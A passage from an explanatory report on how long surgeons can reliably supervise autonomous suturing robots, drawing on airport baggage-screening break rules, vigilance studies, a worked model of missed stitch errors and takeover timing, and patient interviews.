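| Approval points | A little, until they become routine | No | STAR's operator used them, but nobody measured alertness |
| Gaze-dependent control | Requires looking | No | Three people drilling synthetic bone |
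| Monitoring | None until an alarm sounds | Only if it leads to relief | Developers, with simulated signs of fatigue |
| Relief and pauses | Little | Yes | Surgeons tried the second time-out, without results on its effectiveness |

If watching depletes attention, relief is the best choice and requiring the surgeon to look at the drill continuously is the worst, because it removes the small rests between stitches. If boredom is the main problem, manual stitches and questions about the tissue should help more. If attention shrinks during easy work, readiness depends on how demanding the last few minutes were. A colleague arriving from a quiet coffee break might then handle a haemorrhage no better than the surgeon at the console, while one coming straight from another operation might handle it well.

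Researchers could compare activity and rest directly by interrupting a row of robotic stitches after 25 minutes. One group of surgeons would place a stitch by hand, while a second group of equal size would spend the same two minutes away from the screen. Both groups would then watch for another five minutes before a planted fault appeared. The depletion theory predicts that the surgeons who rested would catch the fault more often, whereas the boredom theory predicts that those who sewed would, unless the break relieved the monotony just as well. A third group that watched without interruption would show whether either measure improved detection enough to justify the delay.

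## How long a surgeon could be asked to watch

The 25 minutes in that proposed comparison is a guess, because no experiment shows when a supervising surgeon should stop watching. The figures from other jobs vary. The German insurers advised that a driver with nothing else to do should watch for at most 15 minutes, while Uber, after the Tempe crash, gave its operators a break every two hours.

A limit on how long a surgeon watches would depend on how often the robot makes errors, how easy they are to see, how soon they cause harm, and how tired the surgeon was at the start. These factors vary between robots and operations, and even between two stitches in the same row.

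### The 20-minute rule at airports

European law limits continuous watching in one job, the X-ray screening of cabin baggage. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes without a break and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the law in February 2026 but did not change this limit.

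The number has a weak basis. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that it did not come from research on X-ray screening. They cite an airport security expert who believes it came from vigilance research. If so, regulators took it from tasks like the clock test and applied it to X-ray screening, and a hospital that copied it would be transferring it a second time, to surgery.

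*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested screeners on a simulated baggage task for an hour. Detection didn't decline, with or without breaks, though the breaks reduced distress. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport, in which 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and 19 others kept to about 20. Software inserted pictures of prohibited items into the X-ray images of real bags and recorded whether the screeners caught them. Both groups caught about 86% of these pictures. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were screening bags quickly. The researchers suggest allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

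The trial provides less evidence about a full hour of screening than its design suggests. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the longer sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so some may have stopped before they began to miss things. Fifteen of them answered a survey, reporting that screening became difficult after 39 minutes on average.

Staying under 20 minutes doesn't guarantee steady detection either. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 test images that 1,482 screeners saw in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. Detection fell slightly even within these short sessions, and fell more when the pace was faster. In both field studies, time had a small effect compared with the differences between individual screeners, so any single limit would be too long for some people and shorter than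 necessary for others.

The screeners in the longer sessions judged about seven bags a minute, while a surgeon supervising STAR would see a new stitch only about every two minutes. Since detection held up at the slower paces, surgeons might be able to watch for more than 20 minutes. But the screeners were also shown a test image about once every six minutes, and the software told them whether they had caught it. Airports insert these images partly to make targets less rare. A surgeon would have no such help, and with a mature robot might go several operations without seeing an error.

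### Counting the errors a surgeon misses

A simple sum shows how these factors combine. For a row of *n* stitches, the expected number of missed errors is

M = e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + … + eₙmₙ

Here *e* is the chance that the robot misplaces a particular stitch, and *m* is the chance that the surgeon misses the error if it happens. *M* is an average over many operations, so a value of 0.4 means four missed errors in every ten operations.

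Every input in the following example is an assumption:

- The row has 24 stitches and takes 40 minutes, so the robot places one every 100 seconds.
- One robot misplaces 17% of its stitches, or about four per operation. This is close to STAR's rate on artificial bowel.
- A better robot misplaces 1%, or about one stitch in every four operations.
- With the 17% robot, the surgeon's chance of missing an error rises steadily from 5% at the start to 15% at minute 40.
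- With the 1% robot, it rises from 20% to 40%, because people miss more when errors are rare.
- Nobody inspects the stitches again afterwards.

The miss rates for the 17% robot resemble those in an airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. Buser and colleagues report that screeners in that study who worked at a fast pace missed 6% of the test images at first and 13% after 30 minutes. The miss rates for the 1% robot are much more speculative, because the laboratory research doesn't show how much rarity would affect a surgeon.

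With the 17% robot, the surgeon misses 10% of the errors on average, which gives 24 × 0.17 × 0.10, or about 0.41 missed errors per operation. With the 1% robot, the surgeon misses 30%, which gives 24 × 0.01 × 0.30, or about 0.07. The surgeon supervising the better robot is three times as likely to overlook a given error, but far fewer bad stitches stay in the patient.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

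| Change to the example | 17% robot: missed errors per 100 operations | 1% robot: missed errors per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41 | 7.2 |
| Robot errs twice as often | 82 | 14.4 |
| Surgeon starts tired (10 points more likely to miss an error throughout) | 82 | 9.6 |
| Chance of a miss stays at its starting value | 20 | 4.8 |
| Rested surgeon takes over at minute 20 | 31 | 6.0 |
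| Second look at the finished row finds half of the missed errors | 20 | 3.6 |
| Rarity makes no difference to the surgeon | 41 | 2.4 |

How long a surgeon could be asked to watch depends most on the robot's error rate. A surgeon who missed every bad stitch by the robot with the 1% error rate would leave only 24 uncorrected per 100 operations, fewer than an attentive surgeon would leave with the 17% robot. A hospital would therefore gain more from a better robot than from any limit on how long surgeons watch.

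For the 1% robot, the rarity of errors matters more than time on task. Removing the effect of rarity cuts missed errors by two thirds, while removing the effect of time cuts them by one third. Relief at minute 20 therefore prevents only about one missed error per 100 operations with this robot, compared with about ten with the 17% robot, even though the more reliable robot is more boring to watch. With either robot, a second look at the finished row does better than relief and doesn't require another surgeon. Whether it could find half of the missed errors depends on how visible a bad stitch is once the robot has tightened the thread.

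The order of the stitches also affects how many errors the surgeon misses. If all of the 17% robot's errors came in the last ten minutes, the surgeon would miss about 56 per 100 operations, compared with about 26 if they all came in the first ten. Where the anatomy allows, the robot could start with the corners, which caused the most trouble for STAR.

The same assumptions can produce a limit in minutes, but the limit depends on what the hospital wants to control, and two reasonable-sounding rules rank the robots in opposite orders. If the hospital accepts at most five missed errors per 100 operations, and the surgeon sews the rest of the row by hand once the limit is reached, the 17% robot could sew for about 8 minutes and the 1% robot for about 30. If the hospital instead wants the surgeon to have no more than a 20% chance of missing any error that occurs, the 17% robot could sew for the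 full 40 minutes, but with the 1% robot the surgeon's chance of missing an error would exceed 20% almost at once.

### Whether a takeover comes in time

The sum treats an error as either caught or missed, but a surgeon can also notice a problem and deal with it too late. A takeover is in time only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

The times below are again assumptions. The extra six seconds for understanding are based on the German simulator study, in which tired drivers were late to check their mirrors and speed.

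| Step | After 5 minutes of watching | After 40 minutes of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 s | 4 s |
| Understanding | 6 s | 12 s |
| Acting | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 13 s | 21 s |

Suppose the robot cuts a vessel, and blood hides the source after 20 seconds. The surgeon would be in time after 5 minutes of watching but one second too late after 40 minutes. If the bleed were slower and left a minute, the surgeon would be in time in both cases. If it were faster and left ten seconds, the surgeon would be too late even after 5 minutes of watching, so limiting the watching time would not solve the problem. The robot would have to stay away from large vessels, or the surgeon would have to keep hold of the controls while it worked near them.

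In this example, fatigue changes the outcome only when the surgeon has between 13 and 21 seconds. Researchers could find out how often that happens without an autonomous robot, by timing how long a bleeding vessel stays visible in videos of ordinary operations. They would also need to know how long the slowest surgeons take, because an average of 13 seconds could include some who need 25.

If a surgeon has until the next needle goes in to catch a misplaced stitch, the deadline is about 100 seconds, and even the 21-second response is fast enough. The danger is that the surgeon never notices the error, because it gives no obvious sign. A hospital should therefore worry mostly about the number of missed errors when the risk is a bad stitch, and about the time available to respond when the risk is bleeding, since a rule that works for one may not help with the other.

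### Guidance for manufacturers

Medical device guidance covers some of the inputs to these calculations. IEC (2017), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives manufacturers guidance on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It lists a more supervisory role for the operator among the reasons for adopting autonomy. Its usability section has clauses on the operator's situation awareness, reaction time and ability to detect the machine's errors. None of the headings mentions watching time or breaks, and the usability section fits within two pages, which leaves little room for detailed advice on either.

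*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the IEC guidance grades autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. This is more useful for predicting fatigue than a single level from 0 to 5 because it separates who does the work from who monitors it.

The review *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* defines what each level requires of the surgeon. At level 4, the robot may request help if it becomes too uncertain, but it must be able to finish without any intervention. If a robot can really do that, a lapse by the surgeon matters much less. But a request for help is useful only if it leaves the surgeon enough time to notice, understand and act.

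*The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, proposes that every automated function should come with a statement of its failure modes, its handover plan and who is accountable for supervising it. Manufacturers could add the error rate and the time available for a supervisor to respond to each kind of failure. Hospitals could then make these calculations with fewer guesses.

The surgeon's chance of missing an error would still be hard to estimate. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020) contrasts making an alarm audible with designing the whole device so that it doesn't lead people to ignore the alarm. A manufacturer can check whether an alarm is audible in an afternoon, but the month-long trials with Volvo drivers suggest that it could take weeks of normal use to find out whether people ignore it.

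### What patients expect

Patients seem to want a surgeon who does more than respond to the robot's alerts. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 adults who had recently had an operation at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The video interviews took place between April and July 2025 and usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. They combined rating scales with open questions, and the researchers coded the transcripts for common themes.

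All participants expected the surgeon to be physically present and to stay actively involved throughout, overseeing the robot's decisions and stepping in if necessary. More than half (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. That share was 43% if the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave the patient disabled.

The sample came from one hospital, and the participation rate was 9.7%, so the percentages may not apply to patients in general. The unanimous wish for a surgeon in the room is probably more reliable than the exact level of support for robots. The interviewers began by describing several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have influenced the benefits participants named later.

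One of those benefits was a less tired surgeon. A 53-year-old man recalled that his operation had been scheduled as the fifth or sixth of the day. "I just need the full attention," he said, and he thought a robot would make the day less tiring for the surgeon. The driving experiments support him on physical tiredness but not on attention. Other participants worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

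A hospital can meet the expectation that the surgeon will be in the room. Patients already undergo operations where a machine performs a programmed step under supervision. *Surgery 4.0* gives the example of laser eye surgery, in which lasers cut and reshape the cornea after the surgeon sets them up. A robot can also be designed to require the surgeon's active involvement, for instance by having the surgeon mark entry points for the needle.

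Nothing in the laboratory or driving research suggests that a hospital could keep a promise of forty minutes of unbroken attention from a surgeon. It could more honestly promise that the surgeon will watch each needle go in and inspect the finished row of stitches, and tell patients that the surgeon may still miss an error. Wu and colleagues showed participants a list of 18 topics they might want to hear about before consenting. Almost all wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would fix a failure. The list didn't include how the surgeon would stay attentive enough to notice a failure.
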